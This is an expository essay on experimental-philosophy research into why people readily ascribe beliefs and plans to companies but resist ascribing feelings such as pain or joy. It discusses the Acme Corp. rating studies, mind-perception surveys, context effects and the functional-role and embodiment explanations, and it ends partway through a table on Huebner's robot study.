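# Competing explanations of why people deny feelings to groups

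## People say a company has plans but not feelings

English speakers say that a company wants to enter a new market, that a ministry believes its own forecasts, or that a court intends to rule by the summer. They mostly don't say that the company is in pain or that the ministry is overjoyed. Philosophers and psychologists have measured this reluctance in experiments since the late 2000s, and they disagree about its cause. They are trying to explain what sort of mind people think an organisation can have, and why people think so. Whether any organisation really feels something is a separate question that surveys of opinion can't settle. The competing explanations also make different predictions about how people will judge newer kinds of group, including large numbers of AI systems that work together and have no body.

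### Two kinds of mental state

Philosophers call a mental state intentional when it is about something, such as a belief that profits will rise, a desire for a new factory or an intention to sue. This is broader than the everyday sense of "intentional", which is "on purpose". A state is phenomenal when there is something it is like to be in it. Pain is the usual example, and "feeling" is the nearest everyday word. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, counts bodily sensations, emotions and sensory experiences such as seeing a colour among the phenomenal states. A state can be both. When a man is upset about a court ruling, his state is about the ruling and also feels like something, so "upset" is an awkward word to use in experiments. Beliefs and plans contrast more clearly with pain, since a person can hold a belief for years without feeling anything in particular.

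Researchers ask people whether a company can feel joy, pain or regret, and infer from the answers what people think about feeling in general. They can't just ask whether a company is conscious, because "consciousness" is not much of an everyday word. Reuter counts 21,011 uses of it in a large corpus of American English, but roughly 13,000 come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many others just mean being awake. In a database of tens of thousands of conversations with children, he found 4,348 uses of "hurt" but only one use of a word like "consciousness", by a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit.

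The organisations in these studies are group agents, which are organised groups that people treat as having goals and acting on them. Companies are group agents, unlike the people in a bus queue. In Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe uses Microsoft as an everyday example. People might say that the company believes Google to be one of its chief rivals, or that it intends to change how it sells its products. They can say this without having a particular employee in mind.

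### The Acme sentences

In 2008, Knobe and another philosopher, Jesse Prinz, published experiments on how people talk about companies' minds. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* traces the beginnings of that field to their article. Knobe and Prinz started with language already in use, searching for phrases such as "Microsoft intends" and "Microsoft feels". People often talk about what the company intends or wants, but rarely about its feelings. A search like this is only a rough guide. "Microsoft feels that the ruling is wrong" reports an opinion, not a feeling in the relevant sense, and a phrase may be rare only because nobody has had occasion to write it.

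Participants then read ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., and rated each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences ascribed a belief, an intention, a desire, knowledge or a decision to the company. The other five ascribed joy, depression, pain, a sudden urge or a vivid mental image. Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that mean ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the belief-and-plan sentences and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the feeling sentences.

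Sytsma and Machery also reran the study with 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh, and got much the same pattern.

| Acme Corporation … | Mean rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| intends to release a new product this January | 6.5 |
| has just decided to adopt a new marketing plan | 6.2 |
| wants to change its corporate image | 6.1 |
| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | 5.8 |
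| knows that it can never compete with GenCorp in the pharmaceuticals market | 5.6 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.0 |
| is now experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| is getting depressed | 1.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
| is now vividly imagining a purple square | 1.6 |

The urge to advertise scored well above the other feelings. Knobe and Prinz noticed the high score in their own data, retested the item, and suspected that chance had inflated the first figure. But the urge scored high in Pittsburgh too. It is also the only state in the lower half of the table that a company could clearly act on, by buying advertisements.

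Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010) found a difference between what people ascribe to groups and to individuals in both Hong Kong and the United States, but it was smaller in Hong Kong.

Knobe and Prinz tested whether people object to attributing any emotion to a company or only to saying that the company feels it. They compared sentences with and without the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. Saying that the company was upset about a court ruling scored 5.3, while saying that it was "feeling upset" scored 1.9. They concluded that people will say a company has regret, in the sense of a state with certain causes and effects, but not that it feels regret.

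However, these pairs of sentences also differ because "regrets its recent decision" has an object and "is feeling regret" has none. When Sytsma and Machery moved the object to the "feeling" sentence in each pair, the order of the ratings reversed: "is feeling regret about its recent decision" got 3.9 and "regrets" got 3.2, while "is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" got 3.9 and "is upset" got 3.0. Neither difference was significant at the usual threshold, and the test was not entirely fair, since "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely grammatical. Still, the results show that the object matters a good deal, enough to explain at least part of the original contrast. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, later varied the object and the word "feeling" separately and found that only the object made a reliable difference.

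Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, writes that the difference between phenomenal and non-phenomenal states disappeared once researchers balanced their sentences properly. This is fair for the contrast between "regrets" and "feels regret", but too strong for the contrast between planning and being in pain, which the Pittsburgh students reproduced. Explanations need to account for why people accept a company's plans far more readily than its joys and pains, whatever effect the word "feeling" has.

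### What a rating of a sentence can show

A participant who gives a sentence a rating of 2 is reporting that it sounds odd. This shows that people think companies cannot feel only if three assumptions hold, each of which could be wrong: that the sentence sounds odd because people think it is false, that they think it is false because they believe no company could be in the state it describes, and that they believe this because the state is one that has to be felt.

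Some sentences about mental states sound odd even when the subject is a person. "Sasha is now vividly imagining a purple square," for example, is a strange thing to say out of the blue. Arico points out that the Acme study did not include a matching list of sentences about individuals. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of a low score is due to the subject being a company and how much is due to the sentence itself. This is less of a problem for sentences about pain and joy, since people often talk about each other's pain and joy.

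High ratings are also ambiguous. "Acme intends to release a new product" may sound natural because people believe Acme has an intention, or because the phrase is a stock way of reporting what its managers have announced. When asked to think about it, some people deny that companies have any mental life. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision on corporate political spending, wrote that corporations lack even beliefs and desires.

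Two lines of research suggest that talk of a company's intentions is more than a figure of speech. In *Finding the Mind in the Body*, Knobe (2011) describes a brain-imaging study he carried out with Anna Jenkins, David Dodell-Feder and Rebecca Saxe. People reading sentences about a company's intentions showed activity in brain regions that researchers associate with thinking about other minds, in particular the right temporoparietal junction. Readers who were picturing the company's executives might show the same activity, so the scans leave open whose mind they were thinking about. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2019) studied how people judge side effects. People are readier to call an action's side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, and Michael and Szigeti found the same asymmetry in judgements about groups. If talk of a group's intentions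 were only a figure of speech, it is not obvious why it should show this asymmetry too.

People's judgments about whether a company can be in pain may not show whether they think it can feel. Many philosophers hold that a pain must be felt to exist, but ordinary speakers seem less sure. In an experiment by Reuter and Sytsma, a soldier is badly injured in battle and feels nothing until the fighting ends; 70.2% of participants said that during the battle the soldier had a pain but did not feel it. Reuter and Sytsma concluded that most people think of pain as located in a part of the body. Others have objected that the everyday concept is more mixed, but if the conclusion is even partly right, some people may deny that a company can be in pain because it has no body for the pain to be in.

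Knobe and Prinz concluded from their ratings that people without philosophical training have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to groups. Wyrwa objects that this conclusion would require evidence across the whole range of phenomenal states, from smells to moods, and evidence that people treat other mental states differently. The objection to that conclusion seems right, but it doesn't undermine the smaller claim that people resist ascribing at least some typical feelings to companies while granting them plans. One can ask why they do this without first deciding whether they group all feelings under a single concept.

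### Perceived agency and perceived experience

Psychologists found a similar division by asking directly about capacities rather than about how sentences sound. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) ran online surveys about thirteen characters. Seven were living human forms: a seven-week-old fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, two adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents compared pairs of characters, of which there were 78, on a five-point scale. In the survey on pain, for example, they judged whether the girl was more or less able to feel pain than the chimpanzee. Eighteen surveys each covered one capacity, and six more covered personal judgements, such as which character one would rather save. The researchers collected 2,399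 completed surveys from 2,040 people who had followed links from psychology websites. The respondents' average age was 30, and most were white, female and Christian.

The researchers then looked at which capacities rose and fell together across characters. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all of the variation. The first, Experience, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, Agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. The two dimensions also correlated with different moral attitudes. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and the more experience they saw, the more painful they would find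 it to harm the character (0.85).

None of the thirteen characters was a company, but Scientific American reports that the same researchers later compared God with Google. They found that people saw both as able to think, remember and plan, but unable to feel pleasure, pain or fear. This agrees with the Acme ratings, which came from a different kind of question.

Perceived experience does not quite match the philosophers' category of phenomenal states, and later surveys that use the scale have the same mismatch. The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by the same three authors, lists how strongly each capacity goes with each dimension, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. Hunger goes almost entirely with experience (0.97, against 0.15 for agency), while joy (0.67 and 0.60) and consciousness (0.71 and 0.69) go almost equally with both. Desire falls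 on the experience side, whereas Knobe and Prinz had put "wants to change its corporate image" among the states that need no feeling. The wording explains some of this, because the survey defined desire as longing or hoping for things, and a company presumably doesn't long for a new image. The analysis also used average scores for only thirteen characters, and the capacities might have grouped differently if the characters had included a few companies and committees.

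### Four explanations and one upset company

Researchers have offered four main explanations of why people are reluctant to ascribe feelings to groups. According to the functional-role explanation, people ascribe a feeling only where it would have the right causes and would guide what the entity does, and they see no such role for joy or pain in a company. Knobe and Prinz favoured the embodiment hypothesis, that people ascribe feelings only to entities with the right kind of body, whatever those entities do. According to the AGENCY model of Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols (unrelated to the survey dimension of the same name), cues such as eyes, distinctive motion and responsive behaviour make people class a thing as an agent and so dispose them to ascribe feelings to it, and a company displays none of these cues. The fourth explanation is that people think about the members' minds instead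 of the group's, for instance because they take a sentence about the group to be about its members individually, as Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) proposed in *Thinking things and feeling things*.

If Acme loses a lawsuit and somebody says that Acme is feeling upset, the remark sounds odd. Perhaps people think the feeling would make no difference to what Acme does. A person who had lost the case might sleep badly, snap at the children and keep going over the hearing, while Acme would file an appeal and set money aside for damages with or without feelings. But Acme also has no stomach to tighten, no pulse to race and no face that anyone could see fall, so people may deny it feelings because it has no body. A third possibility is that people think of the feelings of Acme's members instead. The head of the legal department is miserable and the warehouse staff have not heard the news, and once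 a listener has thought of them, there may seem to be nobody left over to be upset.

All four accounts predict the low rating that "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" received. A person who loses a lawsuit differs from a company that loses one in function, body, visible cues and make-up, so comparing them cannot show which difference lowers the rating. Knobe acknowledges in his 2011 essay that corporations differ from human beings in many ways, any of which could be producing the effect.

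Sytsma and Machery showed that a gap like this can easily arise without any thought of consciousness. They had another 22 students rate sentences about what Acme does. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2 and "is building a new factory" 6.7, whereas "is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2 and "has insomnia" 2.0. This gap is at least as wide as the one between plans and feelings, and people need only know that companies do not eat or sleep to produce it. If people connect joy with smiling and laughing, or depression with lying awake, they could deny that a company feels joy or depression simply because companies do not smile, laugh or lie awake.

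Some of the accounts have more trouble explaining why people readily attribute plans to a company than why they deny it feelings. The functional-role explanation and the embodiment hypothesis both cover plans directly, because plans guide what a company does and don't require a body. The AGENCY model needs something more, because the cues it describes are supposed to lead people to attribute thoughts as well as feelings. Sytsma describes the model as also including slow, deliberate reasoning about minds, so its defenders can argue that people might attribute intentions to a company that way. An explanation in terms of the company's members also has to account for why a plan can belong to the company when a mood belongs only to the staff.

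Better evidence would come from entities that differ from people in only one of these respects. Researchers disagree on how close the match should be. Knobe asks for something almost exactly like a human being but without a biological body. Sytsma and Machery warn that people may treat a near-human android as a person, so they recommend a simple robot that looks nothing like a person. They admit that participants might still imagine the robot to be less capable than described.

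## Explaining the reluctance by what feelings do

According to the functional-role explanation, people look for the same kind of evidence when they judge a company's feelings as when they judge a person's, but mostly don't find any. For example, when a man loses a court case and goes quiet for a week, his friends say he is upset. They know what upset him, can guess what he now thinks of judges, and expect him to be unsociable.

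### The role of being upset

A mental state's functional role consists of what causes it and what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simplified description of pain's role. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the pain to stop, and anxiety. Pain also makes the sufferer wince or moan, unless some stronger desire prevents it. This description doesn't mention nerves or brain tissue, so a silicon Martian could be in pain if one of its internal states had the same causes and effects. The description is harder to apply to a company, because it is difficult to find injury or wincing in one.

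Beliefs and desires are part of the description because a single mental state seldom predicts behaviour by itself. A man who thinks it is about to rain will take an umbrella if he wants to stay dry, but the man in the encyclopedia's example doesn't take one because he enjoys singing in the rain. Predicting what an upset person or company would do also requires knowing something about their beliefs and desires.

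Suppose somebody hears that Donald is upset about a court's ruling. She looks for a cause and finds that he lost. She then considers what else would go with the feeling, such as a belief that the court got it wrong and a wish to see the ruling overturned. Finally, she thinks about what he might do, such as appeal or be rude to his lawyer. These are all consistent with each other, so she accepts that he is upset. She needn't go through these steps consciously, because the explanation only concerns which information affects the judgement.

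"McDonald's is feeling upset" gives her much less information. The sentence names no cause and suggests no particular beliefs or wishes. She also can't use it to predict what the company will do, because people have no settled idea of how a company behaves when it is upset. They do have an idea of how a person behaves when upset, so Donald's friends learn something from "Donald is feeling upset" even if nobody tells them why.

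"McDonald's is upset about the court's ruling" is easier to understand than "McDonald's is upset" because it names a cause, suggests that the company thinks the ruling is wrong and wants it reversed, and leads readers to expect an appeal. The functional-role explanation therefore predicts that people will accept the longer sentence more readily, and that the extra words will make less difference in sentences about Donald.

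However, McDonald's would appeal whether or not it felt anything, so a listener might accept "McDonald's is upset about the court's ruling" as shorthand for the company disagreeing with the ruling and intending to fight it. A high rating would then match the functional-role explanation's prediction without showing that anyone had ascribed a feeling to the company.

### Evidence for a feeling and the meaning of the word

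Hardly anyone disputes that people consider what a thing does when they judge what it feels. *Attribution functionalism*, an article in *Mind & Language*, defends the stronger claim that information about function is the only thing that directly guides these judgements, for feelings as much as for beliefs. Faces and bodies could still have an indirect effect. A robot's face might make people think that it can cry or flinch, which might then lead them to say that it feels. The article argues that the main experiments supporting the embodiment hypothesis don't rule this out, because their descriptions of things with bodies also imply that those things can do more.

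Analytic functionalism is a claim about meaning. It holds that the everyday word "pain" means a state with the functional role of pain, and that the same goes for "upset", "belief" and the rest. This looks circular at first, because the role of pain includes a belief and a desire, which have roles of their own that include still other mental states. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis presented a way round the problem, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, which is to define all the states at once. One collects what everybody knows about the causes and effects of mental states and joins it into one long sentence. One then replaces each mental word with a letter and says that there are states that fit the letters. For the simplified description of pain, the result is:

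∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". Here x stands in for pain, y for the belief that something is wrong, z for the desire for it to stop, and w for anxiety, so no mental words remain. A creature is in pain if it has states that fit this pattern and is currently in the one that fits x. A serious version would need many more generalisations, all of them common knowledge. It couldn't include a discovery about nerve fibres, because people knew what "pain" meant before anyone made the discovery.

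Mark Phelan, a philosopher, argues in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* that this is a factual claim about how ordinary people think, which experiments can test. Lewis had also regarded it as testable, like any other hypothesis about what words mean. Phelan and Wesley Buckwalter reviewed the evidence, including their own experiments with ghosts and robots, and concluded that the claim is probably true. This is a minority position. Reuter finds something of a consensus in the literature that an entity's physical make-up is central to whether people think it is conscious, and cites Phelan and Buckwalter as the exception.

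Even if people always relied on function to judge whether something feels, it wouldn't follow that words for feelings mean functional roles. People who see smoke over a hill conclude that there is a fire, but "fire" doesn't mean "whatever is making that smoke". Similarly, a vet may go entirely by a dog's limp and whimpering and still think of the pain as something behind those signs, which the dog feels and the vet doesn't.

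Eric Thomson made this objection in a comment on Phelan's article. His example is a grandmother who lost an arm in a war and still has pain where it used to be. She would agree that such pain usually comes from damage to an arm, but she calls it pain because of how it feels. Thomson also suggested asking people to imagine that the experience of seeing a red sunset made someone hop about clutching a toe, and then asking them whether the experience had become a pain in the toe. He expected them to say no.

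Phelan replied that he wouldn't expect them to say yes either. He thinks people regard a pain as damage to the body and the experience of pain as a representation of that damage. An experience of a sunset represents a sunset, whatever it makes the person do. This answers the example but weakens the simple version of the theory. If an experience is a pain experience partly because of what it represents, and if representation isn't purely functional (the view Phelan says he prefers), then causes and effects no longer supply the whole meaning.

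Ratings of sentences about companies are more direct evidence of what guides people's judgements than of what their words mean. If people look for the effects of depression in Acme and don't find them, that would be enough to explain why they resist saying that Acme is depressed. They could do this whatever "depressed" means.

### Companies and people do different things

Sytsma and Machery used this point against Knobe and Prinz, who had taken their ratings to show that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. Someone without that concept, who thought of joy as whatever makes creatures smile and laugh, could rate "Acme is experiencing great joy" as low as someone who had concluded that Acme has no inner life.

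Sytsma and Machery therefore proposed that, to show that people have the concept of consciousness, an experiment has to find that they ascribe states such as pain to some things and not to others, even when the descriptions of those things match in behaviour and functional organisation. A comparison between a company and a person can hardly meet this requirement, so they recommended studying people's views of companies separately from their concept of consciousness. They allowed that people might have the concept and still apply it by looking at behaviour. The requirement doesn't show that the functional-role explanation is right, since companies differ from people in body as well as in function.

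Arico raised another difficulty by asking how a difference between companies and people could explain the original finding, which was a gap between two sorts of sentence about the same company. The best answer seems to be that companies do most of what planners do, such as budgeting, hiring and launching products, but very little of what joyful or miserable creatures do. If so, people should be more willing to attribute a feeling to a company when the company can do what the feeling leads to. The fairly high score for the urge to advertise fits this prediction, although that score comes from only one sentence.

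A more direct objection is that companies can do what upset people do. Knobe writes that a corporation can certainly behave in ways characteristic of feeling upset, yet one gets the sense that it wouldn't really be feeling anything. In an earlier joint article, he and Prinz gave an example of something like depression in a company. Suppose Microsoft has a department that monitors its cash flow. When the flow gets too low, the department warns the rest of the company, and the other departments stop what they are doing and reflect on where they may have gone wrong. Knobe and Prinz thought this state had roughly the causes and effects of depression, or was at least as close to human depression as a company's intentions are to human intentions.

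One of Sytsma and Machery's two replies was that Knobe and Prinz had described a company that might exist, while their participants had read only that Acme was "getting depressed". There is no reason to think the participants imagined a cash-flow department and a period of reflection.

Their other reply, which they considered more important, was that one can describe the role of depression more or less abstractly. Described abstractly, a depressed person slows down after a setback and thinks things over, and a company can do that too. But people may think of depression much more concretely. Sytsma and Machery wanted the public's idea of the condition, not a psychiatrist's, so they looked up its signs on the first website that a Google search gave them. The list included sleeplessness, changes in appetite and weight, headaches and thoughts of self-injury. It would be odd to say any of this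 about Microsoft. The Pittsburgh students had found it about as odd to say that Acme had insomnia as to say that it was getting depressed.

Sytsma and Machery then spelled out the abstract role for their participants. Forty-eight students read about John, a stockbroker giving a speech to investors. John describes depression as a decrease in activity in response to a bad situation, which gives time to reflect on mistakes and change plans. He says that Acme is in such a state, and the text describes a warning system like the one Knobe and Prinz had imagined for Microsoft. John advises his audience to hold off buying the shares. Some students read that his reason was that "Acme Corporation is depressed", and the others read that "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed". The students rated how natural this sounded from 1 to 7.

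The mean ratings were 4.1 without "feeling" and 4.0 with it, and neither differed significantly from the midpoint of the scale. Sytsma and Machery suspected that the students thought the broker was redefining the word, and that some were more willing than others to accept the new definition. They concluded that people don't usually think of depression in terms of an abstract role.

The scores are still about twice as high as the 1.9 for Acme "getting depressed". The comparison is rough because the sentences and the students were different, but giving the company a functional state seems to have made the word more acceptable. But if people cared only about the abstract role, the ratings should have been well above the midpoint. "Depressed" is also an ordinary word for slow business, so a student could accept the broker's remark without thinking about minds at all. The test found no effect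 of "feeling", but Sytsma and Machery calculated that it had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a large effect, so it could easily have missed a small one.

Appealing to concrete roles defends the functional-role explanation against the Microsoft example, but this defense can be overused. Whenever people deny a feeling to something, a defender can point to some further effect of the feeling that the thing doesn't show. If the missing effects are headaches and lost sleep, the explanation is hard to distinguish from the view that people deny feelings to companies because companies have no bodies. Very abstract roles cause the opposite problem. Critics of analytic functionalism have long argued that a loose enough description of the mind would fit things with no mind, such as the economy of Bolivia in the philosopher Ned Block's example. The explanation can be tested only if its defenders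 say in advance which effects of a feeling people look for.

### McDonald's and Donald

*Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects* contains the most careful experiment on the wording of these sentences. Arico wanted to separate three things that earlier studies had varied together: whether the sentence is about a group or a person, whether it uses a word such as "feeling", and whether it gives any context, such as what the state is about. He wrote twelve sets of eight sentences. One set began with "McDonald's is feeling upset" and "Donald is feeling upset". The next two sentences dropped the word "feeling", and the last four repeated the first four with "about the court's recent ruling" added. Other sets were about the FBI, a sorority, a battalion, a board of trustees and the Giants football team. Judging from the test statistics, 29 people rated the sentences about groups and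 32 others rated those about individuals.

Participants found the sentences about groups stranger overall than those about individuals. Adding context raised the ratings for groups but not those for individuals, and the difference between these effects was highly significant. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if context had no effect.

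| Effect of adding context | Groups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "feeling" or a similar word | Higher ratings (p = 0.002) | No reliable change (p = 0.84) |
| Sentences without such a word | Higher ratings (p < 0.001) | No reliable change (p = 0.97) |

The word "feeling" made no reliable difference in either the short sentences (p = 0.20) or those with context (p = 0.53). Reuter notes that the gap between groups and individuals came mainly from the sentences without context. People found it much stranger to say that McDonald's was upset than to say that Donald was.

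The functional-role explanation predicts this pattern. Listeners already know a good deal about how upset people behave, so they can make sense of Donald's being upset without hearing about the ruling. For McDonald's, the ruling supplies a cause and a likely course of action that listeners couldn't have filled in themselves.

Incomplete grammar can't fully explain why Arico's short sentences about groups got lower ratings than the completed ones. Some of the short sentences do sound unfinished. "The Art History Department is now vividly imagining" and "Canada's Travel Bureau is having a sudden urge" both break off before the object. But Arico cut the sentences about individuals in the same places. If grammar were the only cause, "Sasha is now vividly imagining" should have been rated down just as much, and completing the sentences should have raised the ratings for individuals too.

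This reply isn't conclusive. Most of the short sentences about people, such as "Gillian is angry" or "Kevin is exhausted", are ordinary, so their ratings may have had little room to rise. Some of the longer versions may have sounded worse. "Sasha is now strongly considering a purple square" is complete, but at least as odd as "Sasha is now strongly considering". The average over twelve such items could stay level while the ratings of individual sentences rose or fell.

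The added phrases also give different kinds of information. "To pursue internet advertising" describes what the travel bureau would do, and "from the attack" gives the cause of the battalion's pain. "A purple square" describes what the art historians are imagining, not a cause or an action. If people look for a feeling's effects on behaviour, the advertising phrase should help more than the purple square phrase, but the averages can't show whether it did. In "The Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl", the context may help simply by making people think of the players, which would instead support the explanation in terms of members.

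Arico also considers whether people use "feeling" more loosely in some contexts than in others. After a Super Bowl win, a team may count as feeling proud in a loose sense that wouldn't apply at other times. He prefers an explanation based on his own AGENCY model, but admits that his data fit both. There are also two possible explanations for why the word "feeling" made no difference. People may have taken none of the sentences about groups to report a felt state, or they may have taken all of them that way, since "angry" usually suggests a feeling with or without the word "feeling" before it. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel pointed out the second possibility to Arico.

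The experiment shows that context matters more for groups than for individuals, and it counts against Knobe and Prinz's idea that people object to the word "feeling". The results fit the functional-role explanation, which gives it some support, but they don't rule out its rivals. A sharper test could compare "McDonald's is upset about the court's ruling, which it can appeal" with "McDonald's is upset about the court's ruling, which is final". The two sentences are nearly the same length and name the same cause. If people ascribe feelings only where those feelings would guide action, the first sentence should sound more natural.

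Context may also matter less than the McDonald's example suggests. Even when Sytsma and Machery told the Pittsburgh students what Acme was feeling upset about, the students scored the sentence well below those about Acme's beliefs and plans. A defender of the functional-role explanation can reply that the ruling supplies only part of the role, because a person upset about a ruling does much more than appeal. This reply is plausible, but it again relies on the concrete version of the role.

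### Why people ask whether fish feel

Knobe and Prinz had a further reason to doubt that people think about feelings to predict behaviour. They asked participants why somebody might want to know whether a fish can remember things, or whether it can feel. Participants supposed that a person asking about memory wanted to predict, explain or control the fish's behaviour, while a person asking about feeling had a moral concern, such as whether it was wrong to treat the fish in a certain way. This fits the link that Gray and colleagues found between perceived experience and reluctance to do harm.

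If people care about feelings mostly for moral reasons, the functional-role explanation can't simply be that people ascribe feelings where doing so helps them predict behaviour. Someone who wonders whether lobsters suffer when boiled isn't trying to predict what the lobsters will do. Likewise, someone who wants to know whether a company can suffer wouldn't care that "the company is feeling upset" is useless for prediction.

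But why someone asks a question is different from how they answer it. A buyer concerned about price may ask whether a painting is genuine, then examine the pigments to find out. Someone who worries about fish for moral reasons will probably look at how a fish reacts to the hook, whether it struggles and whether it avoids the same place later. These are facts about what causes the fish's state and what the fish does as a result. The study asked participants about a questioner's motives, not whether a particular fish was in pain, so it can't show what evidence they would have used to decide.

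Analytic functionalists can also reply that the role of pain includes a desire for the pain to stop. If that desire is part of what "pain" means, even a purely functional view can explain why anyone who believes that a fish is in pain would take a moral interest in it. Critics will say that the desire matters only because the pain is unpleasant to feel, which repeats the disagreement over Thomson's grandmother.

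Moral concern could also affect people's answers. People might not want to owe a company sympathy, particularly one that has just lost in court, and so be slow to agree that it suffers. The fish study doesn't test this. If people do this, some of their reluctance has nothing to do with what companies can do, and telling them more about a company's organisation wouldn't remove that part.

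## Explaining the reluctance by the lack of a body

Tears, a racing pulse and a lost appetite all need a body. Defenders of the functional-role explanation can say that the body matters because of what it lets a creature do. According to the embodiment hypothesis, it matters in its own right. On this view, people ascribe beliefs and intentions to anything that takes in information and adjusts its plans to reach its goals, but they ascribe feelings only to things that also have the right kind of body. Acme behaves this way but has no such body, which would explain why people ascribe beliefs to it but not feelings.

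The two explanations lead to different predictions about an imaginary company that did everything an upset person does. People should accept that this company is upset if only function counts, but they should still deny it if the embodiment hypothesis is right.

The hypothesis doesn't imply that people attribute feelings to anything with a body. A corpse has a human body, and nobody thinks it is in pain. The hypothesis concerns what people think a thing is able to feel, not what they think it feels at the moment. Theriault and Young (2014) distinguish working out what people believe or feel from judging whether they have minds that can believe or feel at all. A rider can be certain that a horse can feel pain without knowing whether it is in pain today.

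Knobe and Prinz also made the weaker claim that physical facts about a thing affect whether people ascribe feelings to it more than whether they ascribe beliefs to it. This could be true of someone who is slower to believe in a robot's pain than in a dog's, but whom the robot's behaviour could eventually convince. It is easier to support, but it doesn't by itself explain why people almost completely reject the idea that a company can feel pain.

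### What "the right body" could mean

Writers on this subject use "body" in at least three ways. It can mean any single physical object that belongs to the thing in question other than as property, so a company's warehouses and lorries don't count. It can mean a living, biological body, which is how Knobe mostly uses the word in his 2011 essay, which mentions flesh and "our biological nature". Or it can mean a body that looks human. In his earlier article for Scientific American, Knobe turned to robots because their bodies look nothing like ours.

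*Qualitative Experience in Machines* (National Humanities Center, 2009) describes an android called Harry, whose body is humanlike but not biological. Harry looks like an ordinary man and behaves like a rather talented American adult, and information flows through him much as it does through a person. But his looks come from brilliant makeup, and underneath he is a computer with limbs. If people require only a humanlike body before they ascribe feelings, they should ascribe them to Harry, but if they require a biological one, they should stop as soon as they learn what he is made of.

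| People require … | Company | Metal robot | Spirit | Talking chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some physical body | no feelings | feelings possible | no feelings | feelings possible |
| a biological body | no feelings | no feelings | no feelings | no feelings |
| a humanlike body | no feelings | depends on its shape | no feelings, unless people picture it in human form | no feelings |

Asking about companies can't show which of these versions is right, because all three predict the same answer. Asking about spirits is a better test of the hypothesis as a whole, which is why researchers have also asked about ghosts. God received low ratings for pain and fear in the 2007 survey, which fits all three versions, but God is a poor test case. People could deny God fear and hunger without thinking about bodies, because an all-powerful being has nothing to fear and doesn't need to eat.

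### The enchanted chair

Knobe and Prinz tried to find out which physical difference between companies and people mattered. They told participants about a chair that a powerful sorceress had given a mind. The chair could think and plan, and it made requests and complained when people didn't carry them out accurately. Participants answered the question "Can the enchanted chair feel happy or sad?" on a seven-point scale. Sytsma and Machery report that the average answer was 5.6, compared with 1.8 when the question was about Acme.

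A chair is neither alive nor humanlike, so this result counts against two of the three versions, at least as strict requirements. It leaves the version in which people require only some kind of physical body, which the chair has and Acme lacks.

Knobe and Prinz drew a different conclusion. They had considered that people might go by how physically similar a thing is to a human being, or might apply a narrower restriction, such as one against attributing feelings to agents made up of other agents. They favoured the narrower restriction because of the chair's high score. That restriction still concerns what a company is made of, but it has little to do with bodies. On this view, people deny feelings to Acme because it consists of people, and they could still attribute feelings to a spirit with no body. This is close to the explanation in terms of the members' minds.

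Sytsma and Machery objected that the chair also differs from Acme in what it does. The chair is an individual, and because it is magical, participants probably assumed that it could show the usual signs of happiness and sadness. It even shows one sign of unhappiness in the story by complaining. Participants may also have been following the conventions of fairy tales, in which furniture often has feelings but companies rarely appear.

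Knobe and Prinz saw that an enchanted company would make a better comparison, but they had no data on one. In such a case, a sorceress would give Acme a mind and it would begin to complain. If people then rated its capacity for happiness as high as the chair's, the lack of a body could not explain the ordinary company's low rating. If the rating stayed near 1.8, the reason might be the missing body or that the company consists of people. An enchanted voice that came from nowhere would help to separate those two explanations, since it would have no body and no members.

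### Robots with brains and people with computers inside

The philosopher Bryce Huebner published a more systematic test in 2010. He described characters who behaved like ordinary people and had either a human or a robot body, and either a human brain or a computer's central processing unit. Each participant read about one of the four combinations and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the character had a certain belief and a certain feeling. The feeling was pain in one experiment, with 95 participants, and happiness in another, with 109. A typical pair of statements was that the robot believes triangles have three sides and that it feels happy when it gets what it wants.

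Participants mostly agreed with the statements about belief. Their answers to these didn't differ reliably between the four characters, but their answers about feelings did. The table compares each unusual character with the ordinary human, corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Character | Pain | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Human body, computer inside | lower than for the ordinary human (p = 0.014) | lower (p = 0.041) |
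| Robot body, human brain | lower (p = 0.027) | no reliable difference |
| Robot body, computer inside | lower (p < 0.001) | lower (p = 0.004) |

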